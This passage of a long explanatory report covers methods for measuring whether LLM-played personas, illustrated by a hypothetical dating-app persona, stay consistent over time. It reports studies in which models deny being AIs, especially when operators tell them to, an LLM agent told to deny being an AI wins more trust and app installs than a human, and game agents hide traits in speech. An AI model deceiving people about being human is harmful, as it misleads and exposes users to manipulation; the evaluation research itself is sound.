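| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Three of the models changed, mostly within the first 25 turns. Sonnet 4.5 already had a large gap after one turn, which is too soon to be gradual drift. The more likely reason is that a model answers differently after a message about real work than after nonsense. An evaluator who compared only turn zero with turn 8,800 would miss how early the change came, so an evaluation of Dana should include several checks in the first day as well as later ones.

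Some systems, including Claude Code, summarise older messages. The researchers compared the gap before and after summarising in 20 cases and found that it rose about as often as it fell, which suggests that summarising doesn't reliably restore the original persona.

The test was probably less demanding than the session lengths suggest. Ding and colleagues mention about 30,000 characters of text before a probe, or roughly 5,000 words, so the models apparently received only part of a session with thousands of turns. The other companies' models were also continuing conversations in which Claude had written the earlier replies, so some of their apparent drift may be imitation of Claude's manner.

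The researchers introduced each probe by asking the model to set its work aside for an unrelated question. When they left this introduction out, Sonnet 4.5's late-session score rose from 0.66 to 0.92, compared with 1.47 after filler. The introduction may account for up to a third of the apparent drift.

In another check, GPT-5 judged the same answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original judge, had scored. The two judges disagreed about whether Haiku 4.5 had drifted when there were only five answers per condition, but with 25 rewordings of each probe they gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82.

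### Drift inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure drift without asking any questions. While a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They also recorded the average when the models answered the same questions in their normal manner. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the two:

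$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here *h̄*₍assistant₎ is the average activation when the model responds in its default manner, and *h̄*₍roles₎ is the average over all the roles the model fully adopted. For any later reply, the researchers calculate how far its activations lie along this direction. A falling value means the model is moving away from its default manner.

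Models moved away from the default assistant persona most reliably when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Programming and practical questions kept them close to it. Dana's conversations on a dating app are closer to the first kind, but *Persistent Personas?* found that a character fades back towards the assistant. The first finding concerns models that start as an assistant and the second concerns models that start in a role, so they don't conflict, but they make it hard to predict whether Dana will drift towards the assistant or away from it.

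Calculating the axis requires access to the model's internals. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose files anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only the text of its replies, so a customer can't make this measurement. A platform investigator may not know which model is behind Dana.

The axis also measures distance from the assistant, not from Dana. If she turned from a shy nurse into a boisterous one, her position on the axis might hardly change. An evaluator with access to the model could build a similar direction from Dana's own early replies, but would still have to show that it tracks the changes people notice.

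An experiment by Ding and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. They artificially moved Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis, but the model's visible answers didn't shift back with them, and its judged score tended to fall slightly as the activations recovered. A result from one model isn't enough to dismiss the method, but measuring activations can't replace reading the messages.

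### What each method mistakes for drift

*Speaker attribution* is a fifth way to look for drift. Software compares features of Dana's early and late messages, such as sentence length, punctuation and common words, and estimates whether the same person wrote both. An outside investigator can use it because it works on messages that already exist. It can also match different accounts by style. As with contradiction flags, the result means little without running the same test on real people.

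All five methods can report a change when the persona hasn't drifted:

| Method | What it compares | What it can mistake for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Judged answers | Scores for early and late answers | The wording of the probe, or a change that the conversation justifies |
| Embedding distance | The meanings of early and late answers | A new topic or a new way of saying the same thing |
| Personality questionnaire | Trait scores | A passing mood, or growing trust in the partner |
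| Speaker attribution | The style of early and late messages | A new topic, or phrases picked up from the partner |
| Activations | Positions inside the model | A change in the kind of conversation |

A change of topic is the most common problem in measuring drift. If Dana talks about work in week one and grief in week six, her vocabulary, mood and activations will differ, just as a real nurse's vocabulary and mood would. Repeating the same probe question helps, but the preceding conversation still affects the answer. *Persistent Personas?* reduces this problem by running every conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order. An evaluator of Dana can do the same. A change that appears late in both versions is more likely to come from the conversation's length than from the topic.

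Adapting to a partner is harder to separate from drift, because people do it too. A real Dana might well start using her match's jokes. Luo and Laban measure an extreme form called *echoing*, in which a speaker abandons its own role and talks like its partner. For example, a simulated client who came for advice starts giving it. With the standard history format, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which two models were talking.

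A language model judge can also report echoing where there is none. Under the alternative format, the annotators found no echoing, but the judge reported it in 3% to 24% of conversations.

Another of Luo and Laban's tests, which is close to speaker attribution, shows a milder influence from the partner. For each simulated conversation, they searched for the most similar one in the dataset and checked whether it came from the same persona. With GPT-4o-mini playing the personas, it did 96% of the time when a second GPT-4o-mini replied, but only 50% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 replied. However, each persona had its own reason for seeking advice, so two conversations may have been similar because they shared a topic, such as a pension. Even the 96% result therefore doesn't prove that the personas had recognisable voices.

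A developer can detect adaptation by running the same Dana with two partners, one chatty and one terse. If she becomes chatty with the first and terse with the second, she is adapting, but if she becomes equally cheerful with both, the change comes from the model. This test requires a developer's access, but an investigator can make a rougher comparison from several of Dana's real conversations.

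None of the five methods can show whether a change is justified. Suppose Dana tells her match in week four that she has joined a drama group to get over her shyness, and by week six she accepts party invitations. Her probe answers have changed, but the drama group explains the change, so this isn't drift. The judge in *ContextEcho* is given only the probe and the answer, so it can't take the drama group into account. Before reporting drift, someone has to read the conversation between the two checks and look for an explanation. They should be suspicious of any explanation that first appears after the change.

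### How much of Dana is left

In the worked example, the evaluator uses multiple-choice probes about how Dana would behave, such as whether she would rather spend Friday evening at a party or at home. The evaluator asks them twice before the conversation starts, and Dana gives the same answers both times, so her agreement with herself is 1.0. In a copy made in week four, 70% of her answers match the originals, so her agreement has fallen to 0.7.

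Some of the answers behind the 0.7 agreement score have nothing to do with Dana, so the score doesn't show that 70% of her persona remains. A probe might ask whether she would return a lost wallet, and almost any language model would choose to return it. To measure this baseline agreement, the evaluator gives the same model the same probes without Dana's profile. Its answers match her original ones 40% of the time, so the agreement score would still be about 0.4 if the persona disappeared completely and the model returned to its default.

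The share of the persona-specific part that remains is

$$\frac{A_t - B}{A_0 - B} = \frac{0.7 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.5$$

where *A*₀ is Dana's agreement with herself at the start, *A*ₜ is her agreement at the later check, and *B* is the agreement of the model without the persona. With ten probes, this means that the model would answer four like Dana anyway. The other six depend on the profile, and she still answers three of them as before. Half of what distinguished her from the default has gone, although the uncorrected score suggested a loss of less than a third.

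The baseline *B* has to come from a conversation in which the model never had the profile. If the evaluator removes the profile but leaves Dana's messages in the transcript, the model may continue to write like the shy nurse in those messages. *B* would then be too high, and the corrected score would understate how well the model maintains the persona. *Persistent Personas?* avoids this by having the model produce its own replies to the same user messages without a character. Those conversations also show whether the model's default behavior changes over time. If it does, *B* should come from the same turn as *A*ₜ.

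A model with no persona may also answer a question about Friday evening by saying that it is an AI and doesn't have evenings. Counting every such reply as a disagreement makes *B* too low and Dana's results look better than they are. Using multiple-choice questions reduces the problem, as does telling the model to answer as an unspecified ordinary adult.

The formula treats the default assistant as the endpoint of drift, which fits the fictional characters but not every case. If Dana takes on the personality of an outgoing match, her agreement could fall to 0.3, below the baseline, and the result would be −0.17. A negative value means that she has turned into someone other than the default assistant, and the evaluator should check whom she now resembles.

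The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If Dana matches on seven of ten probes, the 95% interval for her true agreement runs from 0.40 to 0.89. Even if the baseline is known to be exactly 0.4, the share of her that remains could be anywhere from 0 to 0.82. With 70 matches on 100 probes, the range narrows to 0.34–0.64, provided the probes are reasonably independent. Adding more probes like the one about the wallet wouldn't help much, because Dana and the default model both return it. The evaluator should choose new probes that the two answered differently at the start, and ask each one several times in week four.

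## Questioning a persona to expose contradictions

Every contradiction in Dana's record so far, such as the one about her cat, came up by chance. If nobody asks where she trained as a nurse, she can't give two different answers, and her record looks consistent only because it contains few claims. An evaluator who questions her can choose which subjects she has to make claims about.

*PICON*, an automatic interviewer built by Kim and colleagues, bases its questioning on a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. The report describes three ways to expose a false identity: asking follow-up questions that are logically connected to earlier answers, confronting the subject with facts obtained elsewhere, and having the subject recount the same events repeatedly. *PICON* turns these into its scores for internal, external and retest consistency. It borrows only the logic of the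 questioning. Its human participants knew in advance what kind of questions to expect and could skip any of them.

### The 50-question interview

In *PICON*, GPT-5 asks the questions, GPT-5.1 picks out names and claims to look up, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the transcript. The interview has three stages:

1. The questioner asks ten demographic questions from the World Values Survey, an international social survey. They cover matters such as year of birth, children and occupation.
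2. It asks 40 follow-up questions based on what the persona has already said.
3. It repeats the ten demographic questions.

The first two stages make up the 50 turns, which take a person about 40 to 60 minutes.

The follow-up questions are *chained*, meaning each one builds on earlier answers. Dana can answer "Do you have any siblings?" from her profile. But once she has given her age and the age at which she qualified, she has to work out the answer to "How many years have you been qualified?" from those two answers.

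The questioner usually starts with a name, such as an employer's, then asks about the job title, the manager and the journey to work. When a subject yields nothing new, the questioner moves to another part of the persona's life, and later asks about earlier claims again in different words. If the persona mentions "my profile", the questioner asks who prepared it.

In one published example, a persona says it is a full-time professor at Berkeley and names a course it taught last semester. The software searches for the course and asks the persona to confirm that it found the right one. Because two organisations can share a name, this check keeps the persona from being penalised for details about the wrong one. The questioner then asks whether the job is full-time, and the persona says it is part-time, contradicting its earlier claim.

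The judge labels each confirmed claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the search results. One persona, for example, gave a web address for a heritage tour company, but nobody had registered the address.

### Contradictions that take three statements

One persona in the study gave its spouse's full name, said that a person of that name had died in October 2004, and said that its marriage certificate was dated June 2018. Any two of these statements can be true together. For example, without the spouse's name, the person who died could have been someone else. Taken together, the three statements mean that the persona married someone who had been dead for 13 years.

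Pairwise metrics miss such cases, and checking every group of three instead soon becomes expensive. Dana's 48 checkable claims make 1,128 pairs, but

$$\frac{48 \times 47 \times 46}{6} = 17{,}296$$

groups of three. *PICON* avoids this because its judge checks each new answer against the whole transcript.

Chained questions are also more likely to expose these contradictions, because the questioner can ask for a fact that two earlier claims determine.

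### The formulas, and why evasion lowers the score

A persona that answers every question with "I'd rather not say" never contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues therefore combine two measures into their score for internal consistency. *Cooperativeness* is the share of turns with a substantive answer:

$$S_{\text{coop}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(r_t \text{ is substantive})$$

Here *T* is the number of turns and *r*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*. The *non-contradiction rate* is the share of later answers that don't conflict with anything before them:

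$$S_{\text{nc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-t^{*}}\sum_{t=t^{*}+1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(r_t \text{ contradicts an earlier answer})$$

Counting starts after *t*\*, the first substantive answer, because until then there is nothing to contradict. *Internal consistency* (IC) is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{IC} = \frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}}+S_{\text{nc}}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A persona with perfect non-contradiction and almost no cooperativeness would score about 0.5 with an ordinary average but close to zero with the harmonic mean.

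*External consistency* (EC) has the same structure, because a persona could avoid factual errors by never naming anything. *Coverage*, *c*, is the share of turns in which the persona mentions something that the software can search for. The *non-refutation rate* for one turn is

$$p_t = 1 - \frac{\text{refuted claims at turn } t}{\text{confirmed claims at turn } t}$$

and with *p̄* as its average over the turns that contain a confirmed claim,

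$$\text{EC} = \frac{2\,\bar{p}\,c}{\bar{p}+c}$$

The formula counts all confirmed claims in the denominator, but Kim and colleagues write that they exclude claims the search couldn't settle. For example, if a turn has ten confirmed claims, of which the search supports one, refutes one and leaves eight unsettled, the rate is 0.9 with the unsettled claims and 0.5 without them. Anyone who reuses the score should state which version they calculated.

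*Retest consistency* (RC) needs no second component:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(\text{both answers to question } i \text{ mean the same})$$

In the interview, *m* is ten.

Suppose Dana takes this interview and gives 40 substantive answers out of 50, including the first. Her cooperativeness is 0.80. The judge finds that five of the other 49 answers contradict something earlier, so her non-contradiction rate is 1 − 5/49, or 0.90, and her internal consistency is 0.85. Whether that score is suspicious depends on how real people score.

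### Eight groups of personas and 63 people

Kim and colleagues gave the same interview to 63 people, who answered as themselves, and to ten personas from each of eight sources. One source was Character.ai, a commercial service where they chose characters based on real public figures. Two others, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, are models that their developers trained to play personas. The other five supply persona descriptions or data, which the researchers ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

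| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
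| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched people on all three scores, though Character.ai did better than people on external consistency, and two groups did better on retests. People lost some retest marks because they gave replies like "I already answered that", which the judge counted as a different answer.

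In the first column, people averaged 0.94, so the judge found about three contradictions in a typical interview with someone telling the truth. Five of the eight AI groups contradicted themselves less often than that. People came first on internal consistency because they answered more of the questions. Questioning these five groups mostly exposed evasive or irrelevant answers, whereas Kim and colleagues start from the principle that systematic questioning will expose the contradictions in any fabricated identity.

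The standard deviation of people's internal consistency scores was about 0.05, so Dana's 0.85 is about one standard deviation below the average. Her score is no reason to call her fake, because about one in six real people would score no higher if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

### How 0.96 and 0.20 make 0.31

Consistent LLM comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make a model agree more with its profile. In *PICON* it almost never contradicted itself, but only a fifth of its answers were substantive, and it often gave replies unrelated to the question.

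The harmonic mean of 0.96 and 0.20 is 0.33, while the published score is 0.31. Neither figure is wrong, because Kim and colleagues calculate the score for each persona first and then average the ten results. Suppose all ten personas have a non-contradiction rate of 0.96, but their cooperativeness varies:

| Invented personas | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Five evasive ones | 0.07 | 0.13 |
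| Five more talkative ones | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Compared with a persona at exactly 0.20, the evasive ones lose 0.20 and the talkative ones gain only 0.16, so the average falls below 0.33. The more the personas differ, the larger this effect can be. An evaluator who has only the group averages can't reproduce the published score exactly.

The non-contradiction rate also overstates an evasive persona's consistency, and the harmonic mean only partly corrects this. The rate's denominator includes every turn after the first substantive answer, even turns where the persona said nothing that could contradict an earlier answer. Consistent LLM's averages correspond to about ten substantive answers and two contradictions. If both contradictions came in substantive answers, it contradicted itself in about one in five of them. For people, the same estimate is three in 43, or 7%.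 Evaluators should also report contradictions per substantive answer.

Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model to play personas doesn't necessarily make it consistent under questioning. Their comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the underlying model, because the prompted groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the trained ones did not. Abdulhai and colleagues had trained a small model from 2024.

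### Asking again in a new session

Some personas changed basic facts when questions were repeated at the end of the interview, even though their first answers were still in the conversation. One changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. To find out whether the long conversation caused this, Kim and colleagues started a new session with no history and asked the ten demographic questions again.

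| Group | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The top three groups did worse in a new session, probably because they could no longer copy their first answers. OpenCharacter did much better, which suggests that the intervening questions had made its answers less consistent. But it still changed about four answers in ten, so those questions were only part of the cause. A test within one session can therefore make a persona look more or less consistent than it would in a new session.

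The researchers also had the models choose the most probable word every time and shuffled the order of the questions. Consistent LLM fell to 0.15 and OpenCharacter to 0.40, while the other groups they could test rose slightly. Removing the randomness didn't make the answers stable, and the order of the questions may have influenced them.

Answers change between sessions partly because a model doesn't settle on a fact until it writes it down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a version of twenty questions. A model secretly picks one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, and a second model asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the first model which item it picked.

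GPT-4o changed its choice at least once in every game. It did so on 43% of turns in number games and 23% of turns in games with named things. Yet a judge found no contradictions in its answers, because each new choice also fitted its earlier answers. DeepSeek V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of the number games. Luo and colleagues found that the choice stayed stable when it was written in the conversation. The models are from 2024 and 2025.

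The name of Dana's brother may be undecided until she tells someone. If the evaluator asks for it in ten separate copies of the conversation, she may give several different names, even though each copy is internally consistent. A developer can use this test to find out which details of Dana's life are still undecided. Someone with access to only one conversation will see one name and no sign that it could have been different.

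### What the interview scores leave open

Ten personas per group are too few to rank groups with similar scores. When Kim and colleagues drew new samples from the larger persona collections, Descriptive Persona's internal consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83, matching Nemotron's score in the same check. Large gaps, such as the one between people and OpenCharacter, are much more reliable.

The result also depends on what the interviewer asks about. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues took one persona from each group and limited the interview to a single subject. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some personas stopped giving useful answers, while others kept talking and contradicted themselves. One persona from Twin 2K 500 scored 0.88 on its education but 0.11 on its occupational field. An evaluator who questions Dana only about nursing shouldn't assume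 that her family history is equally consistent or inconsistent.

External consistency depends partly on how many checkable things a speaker names, so it reveals less than its name suggests. Even for people, only 51% of turns contained anything to look up, since most of what people say about their own lives isn't on the web. Character.ai got the highest score because it named so many things, even though more of its claims were refuted than people's were. A real nurse who mentions few organisations could therefore score lower than an invented one who names many and gets some wrong. It is safer to report coverage and non-refutation separately.

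The researchers recruited people for the human baseline through personal referrals, and the group leaned towards Koreans in their twenties to forties. All of them had to answer in English, and people writing in a second language might give shorter answers or choose the wrong word, which could lower their scores. The researchers told both people and personas to answer sincerely. Nobody in the human group played an invented identity, so the baseline shows how truthful people score but not how human liars would.

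Finally, *PICON* measures how a persona holds up under much harder questioning than most conversations contain, and hardly anyone would question a date this way. If Dana's match asked for her manager's name, her office floor and her route to work, she could reasonably stop replying. A fraud investigator might find this measure useful, but a poor score doesn't mean an ordinary match would notice anything.

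### When the persona admits to being an AI

A match may ask Dana whether she is a bot instead of asking about her biography. If she says yes, her answer contradicts the skiing accident, the school job and almost everything else in her claim record. A consistency score would penalize the admission heavily and rank a model that lies about being human above one that tells the truth. Evaluators should therefore leave such admissions out of the contradiction count and report how often they happen.

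*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, measures this with questions that people wrote. The researchers first asked 503 people in the UK about times when they couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a human, and read 50 Reddit threads on the subject. They turned these accounts into short scenes, such as a chat with a bank or a match on a dating app. Then 784 people from 49 countries read four scenes each and typed or spoke what they would say next to find out. This produced 3,152 responses in five languages:

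| What people did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 31% |
| Asked about the person | "Are you married?" | 18% |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | "Can we video call?" | 11% |
| Tried to trick the software | An order to ignore its instructions and give a recipe | 3% |
| Didn't test for AI | Carried on, left, or asked where the caller got their number | 37% |

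In dating scenes, people asked directly less often and more often requested things like video calls. The researchers suggest that a direct question could offend a real match. Only the 18% who asked about the person did anything like *PICON*'s questioning, and even they usually asked one question rather than 50. Participants were also responding to imagined conversations and had been told to find out, so real matches probably test each other less.

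To measure disclosure, the researchers gave models a role in one of these scenes, with instructions that didn't mention disclosure, and asked them the direct questions. A judge sorted the replies into admissions, claims to be human and evasive answers, and only a clear admission counted as disclosure. The estimated disclosure rate for the 17 text models ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1 reached 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 31% and GPT-4o 13%. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the spread is more informative than any one model's position.

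The scene also made a large difference. Text models admitted to being an AI in 72% of cases when they were collecting information, 61% when they played a companion and 40% in customer service, but only 17% on a dating app. The average rate for a model would therefore be a poor estimate for Dana. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text models' answers, compared with 18% for the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI only about 40% of the time with the least effective wordings.

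An evaluator might hope to overcome a low rate by repeating the question. With a 17% chance each time, five independent attempts would produce at least one admission in

$$1 - 0.83^5 = 0.61$$

of cases. But the attempts aren't independent. When the researchers repeated exactly the same test five times, most text models gave the same kind of reply in all five runs in at least 70% of cases. Asking in several different ways should reveal more about a persona than asking the same way several times.

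A model's disclosure rate is also a poor guide to how a persona behaves when its operator wants to hide the truth. In a further test of the six models that disclosed most, one sentence from the operator telling them not to disclose cut their rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role to below 5% with that instruction. An evaluation of Dana therefore has to test the system as its operator runs it.

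Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often, less often or equally often, depending on the topic. Twenty turns are very few compared with Dana's weeks of messages.

Some models also disclosed that they were AIs without being asked. In the social media scenes, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in reply to 61% of personal questions, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large never did. Researchers disagree more about whether models should disclose in these cases than about what they should do when asked directly. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should drop its role when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI. If a question only assumes human experience, the model may correct the user but doesn't have to. Under those rules, Dana would have to disclose that she is an AI to a match who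 asked whether she was real, but not to one who asked whether she had ever been married. An evaluator should record the two kinds of question separately, and count claims to be human separately from evasive replies, because only the claims add a false statement to Dana's record.

### When showing a trait has a cost

In the personality tests described so far, a persona loses nothing by staying in character. But Dana's shyness might put off a match who says he wants someone outgoing, and she could sound confident to keep his interest without having drifted. *MafiaPersona* (2026) tests personas that have a reason to hide their traits. Seven AI agents play Mafia, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly working against the group. Each agent has an assigned personality, and the rules make it more likely to be eliminated if its speech reveals its traits.

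The personalities still showed. Agents with a highly neurotic persona sounded more nervous in all five model families tested, by 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations, where a difference above 0.8 usually counts as large. The researchers made 102 predictions about the personas' effects before the experiment, and 66% matched the results.

It was much harder to tell which persona a given agent had. Two independent methods of identifying it agreed in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. A trait can differ clearly between groups without being distinctive enough to identify one speaker, and nervousness may be easier to spot than the other traits. An evaluator who finds that shy personas write differently on average can't conclude from a few messages that Dana is still shy.

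In 697 cases, the researchers also compared what the agents said with the reasoning they wrote before speaking. The agents apparently held back some traits, which appeared in their reasoning but not in their speech. They tried harder to make a good impression in their speech than in their reasoning. If Dana accepts a party invitation from the match who likes outgoing women, the match can't tell whether she is hiding her shyness or has lost it, but a developer can check whether her reasoning still mentions dreading the party.

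## Scoring coherence over weeks of contact

On Monday 16 March, Dana tells a match, "Job interview on Thursday, wish me luck!" On Saturday she writes, "Getting really nervous about that interview." The interview should have taken place two days earlier, so her story no longer makes sense unless somebody postponed it. She has evidently remembered the interview, and the two sentences don't contradict each other. A test that counts turns can't catch this mistake, because catching it requires knowing how many days passed between the messages.

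### Facts that expire and plans that fall due

Some claims stop being true without anyone saying so. If Dana says on 4 March that she has a cold and on 20 March that she feels great, she hasn't contradicted herself. The evaluator can allow for this by giving short-lived claims an end date in the claim record (within a couple of weeks for a cold), after which they no longer count unless Dana repeats them.

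Dana's later messages also have to fit her earlier plans. Suppose she makes 12 dated plans in 28 days. She later says that six happened, cancels two, contradicts one, and never mentions the other three again. Only the contradiction is an error. Many people never report back on a dentist's appointment, so the three unmentioned plans mean little until the evaluator knows how many a real person would leave unmentioned.

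*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that poses as a potential victim so that researchers can study scammers. In early trials it said "good morning" in the evening, discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week, and resumed conversations after several days without mentioning the gap. The greeting is wrong whatever else the persona has said. Ignoring a gap is merely odd, but an explanation for the gap can contradict the message history. If Dana says her phone was dead all weekend, the evaluator should check whether she sent anything on Sunday.

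The record also grows, which gives Dana more chances to contradict herself. If her 48 checkable claims are spread evenly over four weeks, she makes 12 a week. The first week's claims form 66 pairs. The fourth week's claims add 498, because each also has to agree with the 36 earlier claims. If every pair had the same chance of conflicting, she would produce more than seven times as many contradictions in week four as in week one, even if the model got no worse. Before reporting that a persona is deteriorating, an evaluator should divide each week's contradictions by the number of pairs added that week.

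### Placing claims on a timeline

To find errors of time, the evaluator sorts the claim record by the dates the claims refer to instead of the dates on which Dana made them. Here are four invented messages:

| Date said | Dana's message | Refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | "I was in York on Saturday" | 7 March |
| Friday 20 March | "I was stuck at home all day on the 7th, waiting for the boiler man" | 7 March |
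| Wednesday 11 March | "Mum's staying with me till Sunday" | 11–15 March |
| Friday 27 March | "Haven't had a single visitor this month" | 1–27 March |

A classifier that takes the first two messages as a sentence pair lacks the information that Saturday was the 7th, so it will probably label them neutral, whereas a timeline places them next to each other.

Two places on one day aren't always a contradiction. York and Leeds are about half an hour apart by train, and Dana could easily spend the afternoon in one and the evening in the other. The evaluator therefore needs the start and end of each stay, at least roughly. Two stays conflict if

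$$\max(a_1, a_2) - \min(b_1, b_2) < \tau$$

where *a* is the start of a stay, *b* is its end, and τ is the shortest travel time between the places. The left side is the gap between the two stays, and it is negative if they overlap. If Dana was in York from 11 am to 4 pm and at home from 6 pm, the gap is two hours and both claims can be true. If she was at home from 8 am to 6 pm, the result is −5 hours, and they can't.

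A timeline also catches some contradictions that appear only when three claims are combined. Suppose Dana says that on one Sunday she slept for ten hours, helped a friend move house for eight, and drove for seven. Those activities add up to 25 hours.

Converting expressions such as "on Saturday" into dates can create errors. On a Tuesday, "next Thursday" may mean in two days or in nine, and "today" in a message sent at half past midnight probably means the day that has just ended. The evaluator should record both readings and report a contradiction only if neither is consistent with the persona's other statements.

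### A week with a human and an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first week-long study of people who didn't know they were chatting with an LLM. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person the researchers had trained for six hours, and the other was an LLM agent instructed to deny being an AI. Both had an invented or personal profile and a daily plan for building rapport. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

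Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew, leaving 22 aged from 18 to over 65 and living in 12 countries. At the end of the week they rated their trust in each partner:

| Scale | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Connection during conversations | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | 0.007 |

All the differences favoured the LLM. A p-value of 0.007 means that if there were no real difference, about seven studies in a thousand would show a gap at least this large. The evidence is weaker for reliableness, the scale closest to consistency, which covers whether a partner would keep promises.

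On the last day, both partners asked each of the 22 participants to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the LLM's request and four (18%) with the human's. The strength of this result depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the LLM, six people complied only with the LLM, and the p-value is 0.03. If just one person complied only with the human, the p-value rises to 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which could explain part of the gap.

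Neither trust nor compliance measures whether a persona is coherent, and a persona can score high on trust but poorly on coherence. The LLM sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, but participants readily accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". When participants did have doubts, it was usually because of how much their partner seemed to know.

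The difference in trust may also have more to do with attention than with identity. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM, and several praised it as a good listener. The human partners chatted as part of their regular work.

After learning that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That may explain why people reported noticing signs they had previously dismissed, but it can't by itself explain their accuracy, since random guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. The conversations must have contained real differences. But participants had an easier task than Dana's match, because they knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two. He is talking only to Dana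 and has no reason to look for signs of an AI.

The sample was small and came largely from one university's community. Participants had agreed to chat every day, so the study can't show whether they would have stayed in touch otherwise. The human partners weren't experienced scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending money. Gressel and colleagues limited the study to a week to reduce the risk of emotional attachment, and they acknowledge that this kept them from "evaluating whether an LLM can maintain a consistent persona over extended periods".

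### Contacts longer than a week

Longer conversations have taken place in systems built to study scammers. Spokoyny and colleagues describe one that lasted 28 days and moved from a social network to WhatsApp after five days. The persona, a software engineer called Jason, gave his age, occupation and bedtime. When the researchers ended the contact, the scammer wrote that he or she was very worried about Jason. This shows that month-long contact is possible, but it is a single example, chosen to illustrate how the system works. People also had to approve sensitive steps such as changing platforms, so the result is partly their work.

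*Anansi* (2026), a later system that engages job scammers, has the same problem. It keeps one set of personal details throughout a conversation, even if the platform changes or a different scammer takes over. Staff monitor the messages and step in when a reply looks suspicious or artificial. That makes sense for an investigation, but a coherence score for the finished transcript would measure the staff as well as the model. An evaluator should record each intervention and score the model's original reply separately.

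*Send to which account?* (2025), which evaluates a tool for wasting scammers' time, lists persona coherence among the measures for earlier systems. There the term means agreement with a predefined persona across the dialogue, so it wouldn't cover details that come up only in conversation.

### How consistent people are after two weeks

People change their answers too. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 US adults twice, two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. If Dana changed one answer in five, she would be about as consistent as they were.

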